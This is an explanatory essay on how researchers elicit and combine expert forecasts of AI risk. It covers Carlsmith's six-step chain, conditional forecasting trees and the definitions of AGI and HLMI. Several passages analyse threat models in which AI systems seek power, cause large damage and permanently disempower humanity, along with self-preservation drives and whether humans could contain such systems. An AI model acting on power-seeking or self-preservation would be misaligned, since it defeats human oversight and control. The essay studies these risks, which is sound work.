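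Interviews can also record the assumptions behind a forecast. One frontier company researcher in the 2025 study followed the work of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling about every four months, so "you can put it on a calendar", and perhaps five more doublings would bring AI to 40-hour tasks. Five doublings would take about 20 months, which points to spring 2027. A survey might have recorded only the year, but a reader of the transcript can work out a new date if the doubling time changes.

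The same researcher would not predict what came after self-improvement began, comparing it to an event horizon that nobody can see past. Other interviewees were reluctant to give numbers even for much more ordinary questions. Owen's participants hesitated to say how much time automatic debugging would save them, and Forethought's fifth researcher gave no figure for a single project, but did give one for ten years of progress in the whole field. When a survey requires a number, such people give one anyway, and the results don't distinguish it from a number that someone had thought about for years.

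### What the counts cannot show

Interviews are much worse evidence of how common a view is. Field and colleagues rightly make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers, since only 14% of the people they invited took part. Of those who did, 80% ranked automated research among the worst risks. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 157 people ranked it that way, to 97%, if all of them did.

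A case between those extremes is also worrying. Suppose exactly half of the 182 held this view. To end up as 20 of the 25, they would have had to accept four times as often as the rest (20 of 91 against 5 of 91). That would be a strong bias, but a busy sceptic has little reason to spend an hour on a scenario they consider far-fetched. Choosing names at random doesn't solve this problem. Gates did so for most of the 2022 interviews, and recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted that way responded.

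The team was also more likely to invite people interested in the subject, since it looked for authors and workshop participants who worked on it. It found some contacts through a training programme in AI safety research. The team did ask participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which probably brought in a wider range of arguments but doesn't make the proportions representative. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

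Unlike mental models interviewers, Field's team introduced expert ideas early so that everyone would be discussing the same thing. They asked whether participants could imagine a "positive feedback loop", and whether automated research might significantly amplify other risks. Some of the 18 people who worried about amplification may have been agreeing with the suggestion. The team kept the definition of ASARA broad to avoid leading participants. But both a coding assistant and a system that replaces the entire research staff can "meaningfully contribute" to a frontier model, so two people rating the risk could have had very different systems in mind.

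Gates's interviews suggest that this kind of conversation can change people's views. The question about timing followed a short speech on the past decade of AI progress. Of the 30 people who said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

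Field developed the interview codes alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have coded the interviews the same way. The counts also seem to depend on the counting method. In the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. In the results, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, four expected public release and six gave a mixed answer.

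Using Claude to sort the answers is reasonable in principle. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on 150 artificial interview transcripts about refugees' needs. Several were about as reliable as experienced human coders when given a fixed list of categories, but models varied in how well they recognised needs that people expressed indirectly. Long, hedged answers from AI researchers could be similarly hard to classify.

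A bigger concern is that errors may differ between groups. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that much older models made mistakes that varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, which can create or hide a difference between groups. Field and colleagues' published example prompt includes whether the participant works at a frontier company or in academia, so if a transcript was ambiguous, Claude could have been influenced by what people in that kind of job usually think. With only nine academics, two wrong codes would shift the group's result by 22 percentage points. Participants on both sides described the divide between companies and universities themselves, so the evidence for it doesn't come from Claude alone, but its size on the charts might depend entirely on Claude's coding.

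A second person could check this by coding the transcripts without knowing where anybody worked. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), an unrelated interview study, reports agreement of 0.764 between a researcher and Claude. Neither is guaranteed to be accurate, but the figure lets readers see how often the two differed. Field and colleagues report no such figure, and they told participants that they would delete the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete. Gates got permission from 83 researchers to share their transcripts, so anyone who doubts the coding of the 2022 interviews can redo much of it.

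## Diagrams and conditional questions that split a forecast into parts

To find out how much a forecast depends on each factor, researchers ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. They then combine the answers into an overall probability. Interviews and influence diagrams without numbers don't show how much each factor affects the forecast.

### From arrows to a number

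Suppose a forecaster thinks the date of AGI depends only on whether governments pass a law by 2030 limiting the largest training runs. They put the chance of such a law at 30%. They give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 if the law passes and 60% if it does not. The overall chance of AGI by 2036 is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%.

These answers also commit the forecaster to lowering their forecast from 54% to 40% if the law passes. If that drop seems too large to them, they should change at least one of the three answers.

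A diagram with such probabilities attached is called a Bayesian network. Each factor needs a probability for every combination of values of the factors that point to it, so a factor with two yes-or-no factors pointing to it needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

Engineers have long used similar methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a major accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. They doubt that the method transfers easily to AI. Engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment. It is also difficult to get experts to give well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the events occur.

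### Carlsmith's six steps

The simplest design is a chain of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to follow. Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known chain for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The chain concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.

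In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of each step in the same chain. The table shows their median answers next to Carlsmith's. Every step has to happen by 2070, and each percentage after the first is the probability of that step if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
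| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 40% |
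| **All six multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith's calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Raising the third and fifth steps from 40% to 57% would have been enough to do this. He describes the estimate as unstable. When he entered low and high figures for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time.

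The superforecasters' figures give a 42% chance that the first three steps all happen, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. But if those steps happen, the superforecasters' figures imply a 0.5% chance that the last three follow, compared with 25% for his. They disagree with him about what happens once people are using dangerous systems, especially whether people would regain control. A reader who saw only the two totals might have guessed that the superforecasters expected slower progress in AI.

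The superforecasters also gave an overall probability of 1%, which is five times the 0.2% produced by multiplying their median answers to each step. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because the median answers to different steps can come from different people. A reader should therefore not treat 0.2% as the group's forecast.

The comparison showed where he and the superforecasters disagreed but did little to resolve the disagreement. He changed his view only slightly after reading their reviews, because their arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions was less proven.

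### What a chain leaves out

Catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes people using AI to seize power. It also excludes everything after 2070, which may matter a great deal. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

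Some reviewers thought a single chain of conditions was the wrong structure. Nate Soares, a researcher who considers catastrophe likely, argued that it would be more natural to think of several routes to disaster than one route with many conditions. The choice of structure can greatly change the risk estimate. A chain of six things that must all go wrong tends to produce a small risk. But if safety requires six things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones went right, all six go right only 53% of the time, which leaves a 47% risk.

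Carlsmith restated the argument in positive terms, as the chance of being fine at each step, and found about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is a weak test of the objection because he kept his probabilities consistent, so a 65% chance that a step happens became a 35% chance that it does not. The restatement might have revealed an effect of the wording, but it still assumes that disaster needs all six steps.

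Long chains can also make the final probability too low, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who is nearly certain of each of ten steps but gives each one 90% ends up with only 35%. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which again came to about 5%. He admits that he was already used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is not very reassuring. He also points out that a shorter chain has its own bias, because it can hide conditions that all have to hold.

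Any number of steps influences the estimate, but asking for the total probability separately shows whether the two results conflict. If a forecaster gives 10% when asked directly but their answers to the steps multiply to 1%, one of the two figures is wrong, or the chain omits something they are worried about.

### A larger map of the debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to include the paths and connections that a single chain omits. It built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and drew a much larger influence diagram, which it described in a 2022 report. Its parts cover:

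- what analogies, such as the evolution of human intelligence, suggest about AI
- the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, a term close to AGI
- how fast AI would improve after that, and whether progress would come in jumps
- whether training might produce systems that pursue goals of their own
- whether safety research could help
- the ways in which people might lose control

One advantage of such a diagram is that a belief can affect several parts of it at once. For example, someone who thinks human intelligence comes from a simple method and a lot of brain tissue may expect AGI early, since developers can add computing power, and may also expect AI to pass the human level quickly. They enter the belief in the diagram once and the arrows carry it to both places, whereas in a chain they have to remember to account for it at every step it affects.

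The disadvantage of mapping the whole debate is the amount of work. Carlsmith's chain takes six numbers, and about thirty people have filled it in. A full map needs far more numbers, including many conditional probabilities that nobody has thought about before. The team's software can accept probabilities, but the 2022 report is mainly a guide to the arguments and has no headline forecast. It is most useful for finding where two people disagree, which they can do by marking the statements they reject, without giving any numbers.

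### Asking experts to build their own trees

Both of these designs give people a diagram that somebody else has drawn. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked people to make their own. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Each interview took about an hour and followed the same basic steps:

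1. The person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Extinction here meant a population below 5,000.
2. They thought of events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.
3. They picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that it had happened.
4. They repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had happened.

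The result is a small tree, with a new probability of extinction after each event. The team offered $1,000 to anybody whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Staff then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether an event has happened. One expert, for example, suggested that AI systems might start to exclude people from ordinary life. The final question counts this as having happened if any of several events occurs by 2030, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

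### Scoring a question by what its answer would teach

McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by value of information. This measures how much a person expects to learn about a larger question, called U, from the answer to a smaller one, called C. Here U is whether AI causes extinction by 2100. The formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between the new probability, p, and the old one, q:

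D(p, q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the answer does not change the probability, and it grows with the size of the change. The formula weights each change by how likely the person thinks it is, so an event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if the person thinks it will almost certainly not happen.

Take somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and is considering two invented warning signs:

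| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of extinction if it does | 30% | 90% |
| Risk of extinction if it does not | 5% | 9.2% |
| Value of information | 0.064 bits | 0.026 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 13.6% | 5.5% |

Sign B would be far more alarming if it appeared, but asking about sign A is worth more than twice as much. The last row divides the score by 0.469 bits, the amount this person would learn from being told for certain whether extinction will happen. Expressing the score as a share of that amount makes it fair to compare people who start with very different estimates of the risk.

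The third row follows from the rest, because the two possible risks, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the original 10%. For sign A, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The chance of the sign multiplied by the risk if it happens therefore can't be more than the overall risk. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often broke this rule at first, so the survey included a check that prompted people to revise their answers.

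### Which questions came out as informative

After a quick first round to narrow down the list, eight superforecasters rated the remaining questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. In an earlier project, they had debated AI risk at length with experts who were worried about it. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.25%. Eleven experts, whose average estimate was 17%, rated a few questions each.

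McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from the interviews with popular AI questions on public forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average. One popular question, on whether language models would beat people at chess, scored 0.00% for informativeness. The comparison favours the interviews somewhat, because the websites' users were not trying to write questions that predict extinction. Still, the result suggests that the most popular questions are of little use for judging the risk.

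The next table gives some of the highest scores, and some of the largest differences between the groups, as average shares of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems exclude many people from voting, travel, banking or other basic activities by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
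| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts conclude by 2030 that a pathogen able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of whether it does what people intend | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The event in the last question would move the two groups' estimates of the risk in opposite directions. If no such AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that no AGI of any kind had been built. The experts seem to have imagined a world with powerful AI that nobody had made safe. Learning that the event had happened would therefore widen the gap between the two groups' estimates.

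Other scores depend heavily on one person. The question about exclusion from basic activities averaged 3.6% among the eight superforecasters, but one of them scored it at 25%, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of their total risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%). The average doesn't represent the group's view, though this person's view may be coherent and carefully considered. Each expert question had only four to six answers, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

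There is firmer evidence that the experts found later questions much more informative than early ones. Questions due by 2030 averaged 0.6% of the maximum informativeness, and those due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9%. The answer to even the most informative early question would remove only about 1% of the experts' uncertainty. If they are right about how they would react to the answers, the disagreement over extinction will probably be much the same in 2030, whatever happens before then.

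### Networks for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a better test of these methods than extinction because it has a history. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including ransomware. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success depends on a sequence of steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

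The team first estimated the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases and intelligence about threats. It then asked how they would change if attackers had AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill. An invented example shows how modest changes add up:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
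| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$50 million** | **$240 million** |

Each factor at most doubles, but the expected damage rises almost fivefold. The table also shows which change matters most. Keeping the number of attempts at ten would halve the total, while stopping the extra attackers from joining would cut it by a third.

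Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine models. They answered separately, discussed their differences and then answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Their estimates of AI's effect varied more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than for the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

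The estimates also spread out as the test tasks got harder. The hardest tasks represented abilities that AI did not yet reliably have, so the experts had no examples of attacks that used them. The wider spread is a reasonable response to missing evidence, but it makes the models' estimates least certain for the future systems that policymakers most want to know about.

Language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine models, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' estimates were less uncertain than those of human experts, especially for more capable AI, and usually showed AI helping attackers less. The narrower ranges do not reflect better knowledge, because the language models had no more experience of such attacks than anyone else.

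In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time already increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can say which ones they would change. Some of the estimates, such as how often attacks succeed, can later be compared with records of real attacks, but the last two steps of Carlsmith's chain can't be checked against real events until it is too late to use the answer.

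### When the inputs are uncertain

The cyber experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor. Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. A computer picks a random value for each factor, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times and records the spread of the results.

The spread can be very lopsided. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are eight equally likely combinations:

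| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average chance is 12.5%, the same as for three steps at 50% each. But the chance is below 1% in four of the eight combinations and above 12.5% in only one, which contributes almost three-quarters of the average. A low value for one step lowers the whole product, and a high value for another cannot make up for it, because multiplying by a probability never increases the product.

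A health economist applied this reasoning to a version of Carlsmith's chain in a 2022 essay for a contest on AI forecasts. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The questions left out the 2070 deadline and assumed that somebody does build AGI. The economist then simulated 5,000 forecasts, taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. The average risk was just under 10%, but about half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

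The essay concluded that the world is more likely than not to be a low-risk one, and gave 1.6% as its best single estimate. That figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. Commenters correctly objected that it was the wrong average for a bet. In the three-step example, the same method gives about 3%. But if the eight combinations were equally likely, the catastrophe would happen about 125 times in 1,000, so 12.5% is the right single number for a decision, and anybody who had offered odds based on 3% would lose a lot of money.

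The essay's advice does not depend on which average is right. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending money to find out which. The survey results suggested that one of the most useful things to know is whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. This was also one of the steps on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith differed most.

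### Steps that move together

Mixing answers from different respondents assumes that the steps are unrelated, which is probably wrong. Someone who thinks it is hard to make AI do what people intend will often also think it is hard to stop an AI system that has gone wrong. When the economist instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the average risk rose from just under 10% to about 17%.

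In the three-step example, suppose each step has a 90% chance in a "hard" world and a 10% chance in an "easy" one, and the two worlds are equally likely. The average risk is then (72.9% + 0.1%) / 2, or 36.5%, almost three times as high as before.

A forecaster can still get the right answer by multiplying, but only by learning from each step along the way:

- **First step.** The chance is 50%, since the two worlds are equally likely.
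- **Second step.** If the first step has happened, the world is probably the hard one, so the chance rises to 82%.
- **Third step.** If both have happened, the chance rises to 89%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%. Someone who answered 50% to each question, based on how things looked at the start, would get 12.5%.

Carlsmith lists this among the possible biases in his own estimate, because it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps were true. His fifth step asks people to picture a world in which AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. Anyone who answers with today's world in mind will probably be too confident that people would regain control.

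Dependence can also make a later step less likely. A smaller disaster, for example, might frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith expects such warnings, which is one reason he does not give the fourth step a higher probability. A forecaster therefore can't correct for dependence by raising every answer after the first.

Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by running the simulation separately for each expert and then pooling the results, so they never multiply one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers by another's low estimate of the damage.

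### Whether people recognize their own view

Even a sound calculation can misrepresent someone's views if the diagram does not match how they think. Carlsmith split the problem into six steps that felt right to him. A reviewer who mainly fears that a government will use AI to rule by force can assign a probability to each step, but the result will not reflect that fear.

Letting people build their own trees should help, but some could not do so in the form the researchers needed. One of the 24 people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed would say only that the risk of extinction was above 0.1% and below 50%. Others, mostly older professors, did not keep to the format, and staff sometimes could not turn their answers into forecasting questions. The finished set of questions therefore underrepresents people who do not think about the future as a series of events with probabilities.

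Other interviewees said the format made them think in new ways. This helps generate questions, but it means a tree may include ideas the person first had during the interview. Staff also changed some events afterwards to make them more likely to happen or easier to judge.

Another person's tree is hard to predict. Before the main survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked five people they worked with, who knew the worried experts' opinions well, to predict which questions those experts would find most informative. For the 2030 questions, the experts tended to prefer the ones these five had ranked lower. One question, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, had been picked at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts rated it second out of seven.

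Showing people what their answers imply is a better check. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four warning signs appearing or not. A spreadsheet showed each person the overall risk that followed from their answers, so they could change anything that looked wrong. If all four signs appeared, they would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 10.7, and if none did, they would cut it to about a third.

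Their average estimate of the risk itself had also risen, from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of the seven had raised theirs about fourfold since the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two did so because of events since then or because they had thought through the combinations. They suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions are settled, to see whether people change their forecasts as they said they would.

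## Whether people mean the same thing by AGI, extinction and other shared terms

In the conditional trees study, superforecasters and experts moved their forecasts in opposite directions when they considered a world without any AGI that passes safety tests, apparently because they pictured different worlds. Readers can rarely detect such misunderstandings in published forecasts, because everybody uses the same words.

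A forecaster might give a 90% chance that by 2030 AI will do most desk work as well as a trained person, and a 15% chance that by then it will do nearly all of it better than top professionals. If asked for the chance of "AGI by 2030", she could truthfully answer 90% or 15%, depending on what "AGI" means. If she didn't know which meaning was intended, she might average the two and say about 50%. She would then seem undecided about the technology, when she was only unsure what the question meant. If 100 people shared her beliefs but half assumed each meaning, their survey answers would split between 90% and 15%, as if they disagreed about AI.

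### Every task and every job

The best-documented example comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The team asked about two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists once machines, without any human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than "human workers" can.
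- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). Both groups came from the same population of researchers. The survey told both to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is an advantage in itself.

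The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50% in each survey round. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the round that the team published in September 2026.

| Year of survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
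| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Even the latest answers are two years old, so the dates are outdated. But the gap is still puzzling, because respondents expected full automation to come later than HLMI. Jobs are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. Full automation should therefore come at the same time as HLMI or earlier.

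Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and collapses. But this could explain the whole gap only if the FAOL group thought such a disruption very likely. For example, if they gave full automation an 80% chance by 2116 without a disruption, they would need to give nearly a 40% chance to a disruption that delays full automation past 2116 to lower their overall estimate to 50%.

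Before giving a date for "all occupations", the FAOL group also estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in the abstract.

In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two possibilities that occurred to them while testing the questions. People may picture physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks, or they may read "could be automated" as "will be automated", despite the instruction. Participants' answers about which occupations would be automated last count somewhat against the first idea. They named computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers), followed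 by science (77), and no category of manual trades was in the top five. The second idea fits the late dates better, since companies can take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap but change its meaning by describing HLMI as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The gap looks unsurprising on that description, because doing most jobs to an ordinary standard is much easier than doing all of them better than people. The survey's own definition sets a very high bar, as TheZvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, and it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones.

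### What counts as AGI in 2026

Forecasters now more often give dates for AGI than for HLMI, and their definitions of AGI vary much more than those two did. For LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the same article instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is considerably harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional.

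The news site Cybernews used a less demanding definition of AGI when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Under this definition, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed.

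Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, compares LEAP's definition with two other forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an "automated coder" that can take over the programming at an AI laboratory. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave no definition when they announced in September that AGI was here.

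| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | No definition | Already here |
| Cybernews poll | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say already here, 47% by late 2028, 66% by late 2031 |
| *State of AI Report* | No definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that can do an AI laboratory's programming | 2028 |
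| LEAP experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, within a cost limit | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

One person could consistently accept every date in this table. They might think that today's best models match a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks, and that AI will take over programming at the laboratories in 2028 but will not beat top professionals in every office job at a reasonable price until 2050. The spread from 2026 to 2050 therefore does not prove that these forecasters disagree about the technology.

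### Disagreements that a definition would not settle

Some disagreement remains even when everyone is given the same definition. Among the Cybernews respondents, 3.9% thought AGI was impossible, while 22.3% thought it already existed. People can interpret the definition differently because they may disagree on what counts as a "wide" range of tasks. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, interprets the split as disagreement about both the definition and how far the technology has come. The researchers also disagreed about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Just over half (52.4%) thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough.

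Of the 103 people polled, 23 (22.3%) thought that AGI already existed, but only 20 (19.4%) said that current methods were enough to reach it, so at least three people gave the first answer but not the second. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have had a more demanding kind of AGI in mind when they reached the question about methods. These are only a few people, but their answers suggest that respondents may not keep using a definition given at the start of a questionnaire.

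Comparing surveys gives stronger evidence that definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts. HLMI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI in most respects, because it includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The exception is skill, since "human workers" in its definition could mean average ones. HLMI should therefore come later, yet the researchers who answered in December 2024 put it at 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. Either the two groups of experts have different beliefs, or something other than the definition affected their answers.

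LEAP's question does differ in another way, because the Institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by three years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2043. This distinction is easy to lose in a summary. According to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's report on an earlier question of the same kind presented forecasts of what the panel would later judge as the respondents' own beliefs about AI, and the Institute corrected it after readers objected.

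Nobody can say exactly how much of the spread in AGI dates comes from differences in what people mean by the term and how much from differences in what they believe will happen. In the HLMI and FAOL results, the median for one population differed by half a century or more between two nearly equivalent questions. In the Cybernews poll, people who read the same definition still gave answers ranging from "already" to "never".

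### Tools and agents

People may also agree on a definition of AGI but imagine very different machines. Field, who later led the interviews with 25 AI researchers, looked for such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field defined AGI for the respondents as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists.

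Participants first rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The scale had five points: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". For the safety terms, the table combines the lowest two points into one group and the highest two into another.

| Term | Meaning | Lowest two points | Highest two points |
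|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

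Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it too. Many participants were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another. Participants' unfamiliarity with safety terms is therefore partly due to specialists not knowing terms from outside their own speciality.

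Participants then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. They generally wanted AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

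These clusters group statements, and Field does not count how many people belong to each. Many participants probably fall between them. In the whole sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

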